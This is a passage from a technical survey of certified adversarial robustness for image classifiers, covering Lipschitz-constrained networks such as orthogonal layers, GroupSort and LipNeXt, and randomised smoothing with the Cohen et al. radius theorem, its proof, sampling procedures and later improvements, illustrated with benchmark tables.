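This update turns each singular value s into (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = ½, repeating it takes a singular value of 0.8 to 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. Cisse and colleagues applied the update once per training step to save time, so their matrices were only roughly orthogonal and L could exceed 1. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2018), Anil, Lucas and Grosse repeated a similar update two or three times in every forward pass, and at least 15 times at the end of training.

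The Cayley transform gives an exactly orthogonal matrix without repetition:

1. Training adjusts a square matrix θ freely.
2. The layer computes A = θ − θᵀ, so that Aᵀ = −A.
3. It then uses the weights W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. These are orthogonal for every θ.

For example, let θ be a 2×2 matrix with 0.5 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles, so W is a rotation by about 53°. A gradient step on θ changes the angle but never makes W stretch a vector.

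Trockman and Kolter extended this method to convolutions in 2021. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits a convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency, and the Cayley transform makes each matrix orthogonal. Other designs replace the Cayley transform with a matrix exponential (SOC) or a reflection (BRO). *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of such layers, reports training only about 10% slower than with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet-scale tasks.

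### Replacing the ReLU

Even when a network's weights are orthogonal, its activations can reduce its slope. Anil and colleagues studied networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activations, like the ReLU, act on each unit separately and never decrease as their input increases. They proved that if such a network has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. A lower slope means a smaller margin at the same distance from the boundary, and therefore a smaller certified radius.

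The problem arises with the absolute value |x|, which a ReLU network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weight vectors (1, −1) and (1, 1) both have length √2, so the product bound is 2. Scaling the weights to reduce the bound to 1 also reduces the output to |x|/2.

Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units into groups and sorts the values in each. GroupSort with groups of two is called MaxMin, and it turns (a, b) into the larger value followed by the smaller one. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient. To compute |x|, the first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin puts the positive one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both weight vectors have length 1. Leino and colleagues found that MaxMin gave their networks substantially higher certified accuracy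 than ReLUs did.

### ℓ∞-distance networks

Orthogonal layers suit ℓ2 changes but not ℓ∞ changes. For the ℓ∞ norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. This sum is above 1 for most rotations, so the bound grows with depth, as interval bounds do.

In 2021 Bohang Zhang and colleagues avoided weighted sums altogether. Each unit in their ℓ∞-distance network stores a point w and outputs

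‖z − w‖∞ + b

where z is the vector of inputs to the unit and b is a constant. If w = (0.2, 0.9) and z = (0.5, 0.8), the differences are 0.3 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.3. Changing every input by at most ε changes each difference by at most ε, and so also the largest one. The unit is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ whatever its stored point, and so is a network of any depth built from such units. A margin above 16/255 certifies a radius of 8/255.

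These networks are hard to train because only the input with the largest difference affects a unit's output, so most gradients are zero. Zhang and colleagues began training with a norm to which every input contributes and gradually changed it into the ℓ∞ norm. Their later SortNet sorts the differences and takes a weighted sum of them, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. SortNet beat the interval-trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by about five points.

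### Certified accuracy from GloRo to LipNeXt

Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing have the best certified results for ℓ2 changes, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, both in per cent. The GloRo figures come from Leino and colleagues, and the others come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

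| Network | Artificial training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | no | 77.0 / 58.4 | – |
| Cayley (2021) | no | 74.6 / 61.4 | – |
| SOC (2021) | no | 76.3 / 62.6 | – |
| LiResNet (2023) | no | 81.0 / 69.8 | 45.6 / 35.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | no | 81.6 / 70.6 | 49.3 / 37.6 |
| BRONet (2025) | yes | 87.2 / 78.3 | 52.3 / 40.7 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | no | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.0 / 41.2 |
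| LipNeXt (2026) | yes | 92.7 / 81.7 | – |

A radius of 36/255 is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about two-thirds of a brightness level. Over a 224×224 ImageNet image, it alters each value by less than a tenth of a level. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a separately trained LipNeXt certified 22.4% of the images, with 41.0% clean accuracy, while LiResNet certified 14.2%.

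LipNeXt is much larger than earlier Lipschitz networks, with up to two billion weights on ImageNet. Transformers are the usual choice at that size, but their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, so no finite constant limits how fast their output can change. Hu and colleagues therefore combined information from neighbouring pixels in a simpler way. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. So LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

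LipNeXt trains its orthogonal matrices directly instead of computing them from free parameters. Each training step multiplies a matrix by exp(A), which is a rotation because Aᵀ = −A. The steps are small, so I + A + ½A² usually approximates exp(A) well enough. After every pass through the data, the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

LipNeXt's extra size helped less on ImageNet than it first appears from the table. Its certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than that of BRONet trained on the same data. But BRONet, with 86 million weights, comes within half a point of LipNeXt when it is also trained on artificial images.

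### One forward pass

A Lipschitz network classifies and certifies an image in the same forward pass. It also gives a radius for each image, whereas a verifier checks one radius at a time. Leino and colleagues' GloRo network certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while the dual bounds of Wong and colleagues took 42 minutes. Randomised smoothing, which also produces a Lipschitz function but must estimate its output from random samples, took more than ten hours. It certified more images than GloRo (64.2% against 58.4%), but each of its certificates has a small chance of being wrong.

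### Why accuracy falls

The main disadvantage of Lipschitz networks is their lower accuracy on unaltered images. LipNeXt reaches 57.0% on ImageNet, while good ordinary networks reach 80% or more. Researchers disagree about the cause of this gap.

The constraint may leave networks unable to represent good classifiers. This was a problem for early designs with ReLUs but seems less likely for newer ones. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that even ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has proved the same for functions with several outputs, which classifiers with many classes need.

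Hu and colleagues think earlier Lipschitz networks were too small, because they could not even fit the training images of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain.

A shortage of data also limits certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without artificial images, further enlarging LipNeXt raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. Adding artificial images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-weight version from 73.2% to 79.2%. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains would soon require enormous datasets.

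Some clean accuracy is given up deliberately to get larger margins. A network called AOL certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at three times the usual radius, compared with 43.3% for LipNeXt trained without artificial images. AOL's clean accuracy is 71.6%, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

On CIFAR-10, size and data seem to explain much of the gap, since increasing both raised clean accuracy to 92.7%. The evidence is weaker on ImageNet, where enlarging LipNeXt from one to two billion weights raised clean accuracy by only 1.1 points and certified accuracy by 0.9. Hu and colleagues did not train it on artificial ImageNet images, so the effect of more data there is unknown.

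## Randomised smoothing: a proof from votes under noise

The proofs so far depend on the network's weights, and training a network so that these proofs work makes it less accurate. Randomised smoothing needs neither the weights nor a special architecture. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The larger the majority, the more an attacker has to alter the image to change that answer.

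### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

where η is Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each pixel value with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The same σ applies to every image.

This noise is much larger than the changes g can withstand. With σ = 0.5, its standard deviation is about 127 brightness levels, and it moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.5 × 55.4 = 27.7 in the ℓ2 norm. Cohen and colleagues write that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones. The noisy copies of an image overlap with those of a slightly altered version, which limits the share of the votes an attacker can shift. At this noise level, a change of size 0.1 can shift at most about 8% of the votes, and a change of size 1 at most about 68%.

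The attacks by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that randomness alone is not a defence. Cao and Gong in 2017 and Liu and colleagues in 2018 proposed votes much like g, but without a proof. They lacked a limit on how fast the vote can change with the image.

### PixelDP and the first guarantees

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, found such a limit in the theory of privacy. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation on a database so that changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixel values as the records. A randomised computation M is (β, γ)-private for changes up to size L if, for any two images x and x′ within L of each other and any set S of results,

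P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + γ

Adding Gaussian noise to the image achieves this for β up to 1 if σ = L·√(2 ln(1.25/γ))/β. Suppose the classifier gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and let s_A and s_B be the average scores of the top class and the runner-up under noise. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The inequality for probabilities also holds for average scores, so no score at x exceeds e^β times the same score at x′, plus γ.
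2. An attack can therefore lower the top class's score to (s_A − γ)/e^β at worst.
3. Swapping x and x′ shows that an attack can raise the runner-up's score to e^β·s_B + γ at most.
4. The prediction is safe if the first of these values is larger than the second, which means s_A > e^(2β)·s_B + (1 + e^β)γ.

The resulting defence, PixelDP, can also add the noise inside the network, because any further computation on a private result keeps it private. The layers before the noise must not amplify changes to the input, so Lecuyer and colleagues constrained them with the method from Parseval networks. For ImageNet, they added the noise inside a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and placed the autoencoder in front of Google's Inception network. This lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 68.3% and gave a certified accuracy of 59% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.09. A version with more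 noise had a clean accuracy of 57.7% and a certified accuracy of 40% at a radius of 0.2.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) obtained larger radii from the same noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. They used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, with an adjustable order α. The divergence between the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ is α‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²), and running a classifier on the copies cannot increase it. If two sets of vote shares have different winners, the divergence between them must be at least some minimum that depends on the top two shares. The winner therefore stays the same if the divergence between the noisy copies is below that minimum.

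On CIFAR-10, this method certified 65.6% of images at a radius of 36/255, with 80.5% clean accuracy. The best version of Wong and colleagues' dual bounds certified 58.7%, with 68.8% clean accuracy. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, the dual bounds certified 74.6% of images against this method's 69.0%, but with much lower clean accuracy.

### The theorem of Cohen and colleagues

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee. Their formula uses Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2.33) = 0.99. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations.

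Suppose that under noise f chooses class A with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Then g(x + δ) = A for every change δ with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote shares, but it makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p_A.

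Cohen and colleagues also rewrote the two earlier guarantees in terms of p_A and p_B. The table gives the radius from each formula when all the remaining votes go to one other class.

| Share of votes for class A | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues (2018) | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.24σ | 0.67σ | 0.84σ |
| 99% | 0.55σ | 1.91σ | 2.33σ |
| 99.9% | 0.57σ | 2.58σ | 3.09σ |

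The first formula never gives more than about 0.57σ, even for a unanimous vote, because the privacy guarantee for Gaussian noise requires β ≤ 1.

### Proof for two classes

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof involves finding the base classifier that would be worst for the defender among those consistent with the votes at x.

1. Fix a change δ. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud around x + δ. The two clouds overlap.
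2. All that is known about f is that it answers A on a share of at least p_A of the first cloud. The defender needs it to answer A on more than half of the second.
3. The worst f answers B on a region that holds only 1 − p_A of the first cloud but as much of the second as possible. To build this region, choose the points where the second cloud is densest relative to the first, until the allowance of 1 − p_A runs out.
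4. At a point z, the ratio of the two densities is exp(δ·z/σ² + constant). It depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so the worst f is a linear classifier.
5. For this boundary to leave a share p_A of the first cloud on the A side, it must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
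6. The centre of the second cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so the share of A votes there is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Steps 3 and 4 use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which concerns tests that decide which of two distributions a sample came from, with a limit on false alarms. The most powerful such test raises the alarm where the ratio of the two densities is highest. Here f is the test, and the answer B is the alarm.

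For example, if σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes go to A, the worst-case boundary is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 from the input. If the input changes by 0.4, A still gets at least 68.5% of the votes.

With more than two classes, the same argument gives a lower limit on A's share after the change and an upper limit on each rival's share. The two limits meet at the radius R. Equivalently, Φ⁻¹ of a class's share of the votes is a function of the image with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Smoothing gives any classifier this Lipschitz property, which the networks in the previous section need specially built layers to achieve.

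Ford, Gilmer and colleagues assumed a flat boundary when they derived a distance of 2.33σ from a 1% error rate under noise. The proof for the smoothed classifier doesn't need this assumption. A flat boundary is the worst case, so 2.33σ is a guaranteed minimum distance for the smoothed classifier, whatever the shape of f's boundary.

The argument does not depend on the network's layers, weights or activation functions, and f can even be random. Smoothing only requires running the network and counting its predictions, so it works with a network of any size. Interval bounds and relaxations require a rule for every operation in the network and become looser with depth.

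### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is tight. For any change δ larger than R, some base classifier has the observed vote shares at x, but its smoothed version gives a different answer at x + δ. For two classes, the linear classifier from the proof is an example. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about f than p_A and p_B.

A tight formula can still underestimate the true radius of a particular g. If f is a two-class linear classifier, g is the same as f and R is exactly the distance to the boundary. But suppose f takes a one-dimensional input and outputs B between −0.65 and 0.65 and A everywhere else. With σ = 1, 51.6% of the noisy copies of x = 0 fall outside the interval, so g outputs A there and the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.04. At any other input, even fewer noisy copies fall inside the interval, so g outputs A everywhere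 and its true radius is infinite.

To see how far the true radius can exceed the certified one for a real network, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a form of PGD that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They used only images that the classifier labelled correctly and that had been certified at some radius R. The attack found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of these images and within 2R for 53%, so the true radius is at most twice the certified one for about half of them. It may be larger for the rest, but a failed attack doesn't prove that.

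### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from random samples. Their PREDICT algorithm only classifies an image, while CERTIFY also returns a radius. The user sets the failure probability α for both.

PREDICT works as follows:

1. Add fresh noise to n copies of the image, run f on each and count the votes for every class.
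2. Take the two classes with the most votes.
3. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have split the votes between these two classes so unevenly.
4. If the probability of such a split is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

With 100 votes divided between two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

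CERTIFY needs a lower bound on p_A as well as the winner:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and guess that the class with the most votes is the winner.
2. Run f on a large number n of new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the guessed class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for estimating a share from a count.
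4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

CERTIFY picks a class from one sample and estimates that class's probability from a second, because a class may lead in a sample partly by chance, and reusing the same votes would bias the estimate. If CERTIFY picks the wrong class from the first sample, that class will usually get less than half of the votes in the second, and CERTIFY will abstain.

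The last step also sets p_B to 1 − p_A, the largest value it could have, which can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. If A has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 20%, the full formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.27, while CERTIFY would return at most 0.13. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes tend to go to a single runner-up, so the reduction is usually small.

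### A worked certificate

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and CERTIFY counts 99,000 votes out of 100,000 for the guessed class. The observed share is 0.99, but the true share could be slightly lower, so CERTIFY uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145. The table compares this with other counts for the same σ and α.

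| Votes for the guessed class | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 0.911 | 0.67 |
| 990 of 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.99 |
| 99,000 of 100,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, because a finite sample can't rule out rare errors. If all n votes agree, the best lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), which gives a radius of about 3.8σ for 100,000 votes. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

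Requiring more certainty has little effect on the radius. With 100,000 votes, making α ten times smaller lowers the maximum radius from 3.81σ to 3.74σ.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Cohen and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with three levels of noise and tried to certify 500 test images at each level. The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, at different ℓ2 radii.

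| σ | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The best certified accuracy is 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. The zeros occur because even a unanimous vote can certify a radius of at most 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. The 19% at a radius of 2 must therefore belong to the classifier with σ = 1 and 44% clean accuracy. A summary table in the paper mistakenly pairs it with σ = 0.5 and 57% clean accuracy.

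With only 500 images, each of these figures has a margin of error of up to about four percentage points. Each certificate also has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Correcting for this with a formula from Cohen and colleagues lowers the 49% only to about 48%.

These results were far ahead of other certified defences on ImageNet. Even LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network from 2026, certifies only 22.4% of the images at a radius of 1, compared with 37% for smoothing in 2019. However, LipNeXt's certificates have no failure probability, while those from smoothing do.

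On CIFAR-10, the base classifier was a 110-layer residual network. Its best certified accuracy was 61% at a radius of 0.25, 43% at 0.5, 22% at 1 and 14% at 1.5. Clean accuracy fell from 83% with σ = 0.12 to 47% with σ = 1. Smoothing this network gave higher certified accuracy than the dual bounds of Wong and colleagues at every radius. To check whether the network's size was the reason, Cohen and colleagues also smoothed the small residual network that Wong and colleagues had used, and certified accuracy was still higher at all but the smallest radii. They attribute this to the training that the dual bounds require, which sets many of a network's weights to zero, whereas smoothing lets the base classifier use all of its weights.

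The main drawback is computing time. Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on one graphics processor. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images would take about 64 days. In *Trust, But Verify*, a survey of smoothing methods, Kumari, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) therefore question whether the method is scalable, especially for applications that need fast answers.

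Prediction alone needs far fewer samples than certification. PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies. The next table shows its results for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, as percentages of the test images.

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 23 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 30 | 1 |

Using 10,000 copies instead of 100 turned most of the abstentions into wrong answers, so the smaller sample lowers accuracy by only about four points. An operator could therefore measure certified accuracy once on a test set and use PREDICT afterwards. A system that acts only on certified predictions, however, has to compute a certificate for each one.

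### Why the base classifier must train on noisy images

The theorem holds for any f, but it is useful only if f usually gives the right answer under noise. There is no reason to expect this of an ordinarily trained network, because the noise moves every image far from anything in the training data, and almost none of the noisy copies land near the original. Lecuyer and colleagues found that PixelDP networks trained without noise had a certified accuracy close to zero.

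Cohen and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the training images and minimise the usual cross-entropy loss, which approximately raises a lower bound on the log-probability that f votes for the correct class. The training noise should have the same σ as the noise used for the vote. In their tests, any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise did more harm than too much.

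Li and colleagues added to the loss a second term that penalises the network for giving different class probabilities to an image and its noisy copy. This raised certified accuracy substantially. Researchers later found much better base classifiers.

### A guarantee about g, not about f

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g and does not show whether the base classifier f is robust. Suppose f assigns the label "truck" to every image within a distance of 1 of some CIFAR-10 photograph and "frog" to all other images. With σ = 0.5, the noisy copies of the photograph lie about 27.7 away from it, so practically all of them get the label "frog". CERTIFY would return "frog" with a radius of 1.9, although f labels the photograph "truck". Anyone who certifies g but then runs f once on the clean image to save time loses the guarantee.

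PREDICT only estimates g, and its failure probability is over the random noise it draws. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that, with their sampling procedure, an attacker could improve the odds of success by submitting the same image many times or by controlling the source of randomness.

An attacker can also make PREDICT abstain without leaving the certified radius. In the worked example, where the radius was 1.145, a change of size 1.1 may leave class A with as little as 53.6% of the votes. The smoothed classifier still answers A, but PREDICT with 100 samples needs about 67 votes for A, so with that share it would abstain more than 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead. Here, A is sure to keep at least 80% of the votes up to a radius of 0.5 × (2.29 − 0.84), or about 0.72, so PREDICT would almost always return an answer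 within that radius.

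## Improving randomised smoothing, and where it stops working

The certified radius of a smoothed classifier is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so it grows if the base classifier labels more noisy copies of the image correctly or if the noise level σ suits the image better. Since 2019, researchers have worked on both, and on reducing the 100,000 network runs that a certificate usually takes. This work has considerably raised certified accuracy against ℓ2 changes. Against ℓ∞ changes to large images, the method has a limit that no choice of noise can remove.

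### Training the base classifier for the vote

Cohen and colleagues simply added noise to the training images. Three later methods keep the noise and change the training loss.

- SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues published in 2019, adds adversarial training. PGD attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier, by following gradients averaged over several noisy copies of the image. The base classifier then trains on noisy copies of the attacked image.
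- MACER, which Zhai and colleagues published in 2020, uses no attack. It replaces the votes with class probabilities, which makes the certified radius differentiable, and adds a term to the loss that enlarges the radius for images the classifier already labels correctly.
- Consistency training, which Jeong and Shin published in 2020, averages the class probabilities over noisy copies of an image. It penalises each copy for deviating from the average, and the average for being spread over several classes.

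*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) collects published ImageNet results for these methods. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, at three ℓ2 radii.

| Training method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| SmoothAdv | 56 | 45 | 28 |
| MACER | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Consistency training | 50 | 44 | 24 |

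In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) derived a certified radius that depends partly on the largest singular values of the weight matrices, and added a training penalty that keeps these values small.

### What the average certified radius rewards

Researchers often compare training methods by the average certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. The classifier described earlier, which labels every image "frog", is right on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its votes are always unanimous, so 100,000 samples give a certified radius of 3.81σ for every frog image and an average of 0.38σ over the test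 set. With σ = 10, the average is 3.8.

The average also favours easy images for real classifiers, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 100%. Raising the correct class's share of the votes from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to an image's radius. An image at 50% would have to reach about 78% for the same gain, and going from 30% to 49% adds nothing. Taking more samples widens the difference, because it mainly enlarges the radii of images with nearly unanimous votes.

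*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* reports that existing training methods raised the average certified radius but consistently made classifiers less robust on hard images. When the researchers deliberately discarded hard training images and concentrated on easy ones, they reached the highest average certified radius reported for CIFAR-10 at the time.

They recommend reporting the distribution of p_A instead, meaning how many test images reach each share of correct votes. With σ = 0.5, for instance, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires at least 84% of the votes to be correct. The distribution therefore shows the certified accuracy at every radius, apart from sampling error, and losses on hard images remain visible even when there are gains on easy ones.

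### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

All three training methods produce a special network for classifying noisy images. In 2020 Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together count as one base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. With denoisers trained for the purpose, this method certified only about a third of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

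Diffusion models made much better denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined two existing networks: a diffusion model with 552 million weights and BEiT, an image classifier with 305 million weights and 88.6% clean accuracy. A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many levels. At each level its training input is √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Smoothing with a given σ then works as follows:

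1. Find the level at which (1 − a)/a = σ². For σ = 0.5 this is a = 0.8, if both networks use the same pixel scale.
2. Add noise to the image, and multiply the result by √a so that it looks like the diffusion model's training inputs.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate and count the vote.

One diffusion model works for every noise level σ, whereas earlier methods needed a new network for each. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) matches noise levels in the same way for sound recordings. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of images at a radius of 0.5, 14 points more than MACER.

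### Why σ cannot simply vary from image to image

Weak noise limits the certified radius, while strong noise can make the smoothed classifier choose the wrong class. Take the one-dimensional base classifier from the previous section, which outputs B between −0.65 and 0.65 and A everywhere else. At the input 0, smoothing with 100,000 samples certifies B with a radius of about 0.4 for σ = 0.1, 0.6 for σ = 0.25 and 0.4 for σ = 0.5. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier chooses A. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports a similar rise and fall for trained networks, with the average certified radius peaking at a σ between 0.5 and 1.

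The best σ differs between images, but choosing it separately for each one can invalidate the certified radius, because the proof compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. Suppose a rule picks σ = 0.25 at the input 0 and σ = 1 at the input 0.1. The smoothed classifier then predicts B at 0, with a supposed radius of 0.6, but A at 0.1, which is inside that radius.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that earlier methods with a separate σ for each image had this gap in their proofs. They also showed that in high dimensions σ can change only very slowly from one image to the next for the usual proof to work, because high-dimensional Gaussian noise has a nearly constant length. For a CIFAR-10 image, that length is about 55.4σ, give or take 0.7σ. Raising σ by 5% adds 2.8σ, so the two clouds of noisy images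 barely overlap and the votes under one provide almost no information about the votes under the other. Súkeník and colleagues designed a rule that keeps σ within this limit, but according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) it brought no notable gain in certified accuracy.

Other researchers stored a region with its own fixed σ around each image the system had seen. This keeps the proof valid, but the answer for an image can depend on which images came before it.

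Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, removed the need for this memory. They observed that σ doesn't have to be the same everywhere, only throughout the ball the certificate covers. Inside that ball, the classifier is an ordinary smoothed classifier with a single σ. Their method uses smoothing twice:

1. A first smoothed classifier, with its own fixed noise level, looks at the image and picks σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. CERTIFY gives a radius within which this choice stays the same.
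2. A second classifier, smoothed with the chosen σ, labels the image. CERTIFY gives a radius for the label.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each step may fail with probability α/2, so the whole certificate fails with probability at most α.

To train the first classifier, they computed a rough radius for each training image at every σ on the list, using 100 noisy copies, and trained the network to favour the σ values with the largest radii. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for a single fixed σ. They also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

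The next table gives their certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. All four rows use a diffusion denoiser and 10,000 noisy copies. Multiscale is a 2024 method by Jeong and Shin that picks the largest σ at which it can certify the image.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' method, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Carlini and colleagues' method, σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
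| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Dual Randomized Smoothing beats Multiscale at the three middle radii, but a fixed σ of 0.5 beats both at all three, even though only the dual method's classifier was fine-tuned. The best result at a radius of 0.5 in these 2025 experiments, 64.4%, therefore comes from the 2022 method. It is lower than the published 71% because σ = 0.5 is more noise than a radius of 0.5 needs. The dual method is more useful on CIFAR-10, where it certifies 45.3% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 6.7% at 2.0. A fixed σ of 1 certifies 32.2% and 4.9%, and smaller fixed values certify nothing at 2.0.

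Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, adapt the denoising instead of σ. The diffusion model they use turns pure noise into an image over many steps, and they treat these steps as a series of differentially private computations, using the same theory as PixelDP. A "privacy filter" limits the total effect of an attacker's change, even though each step depends on the results of earlier ones. They report higher clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

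### Uneven noise across pixels

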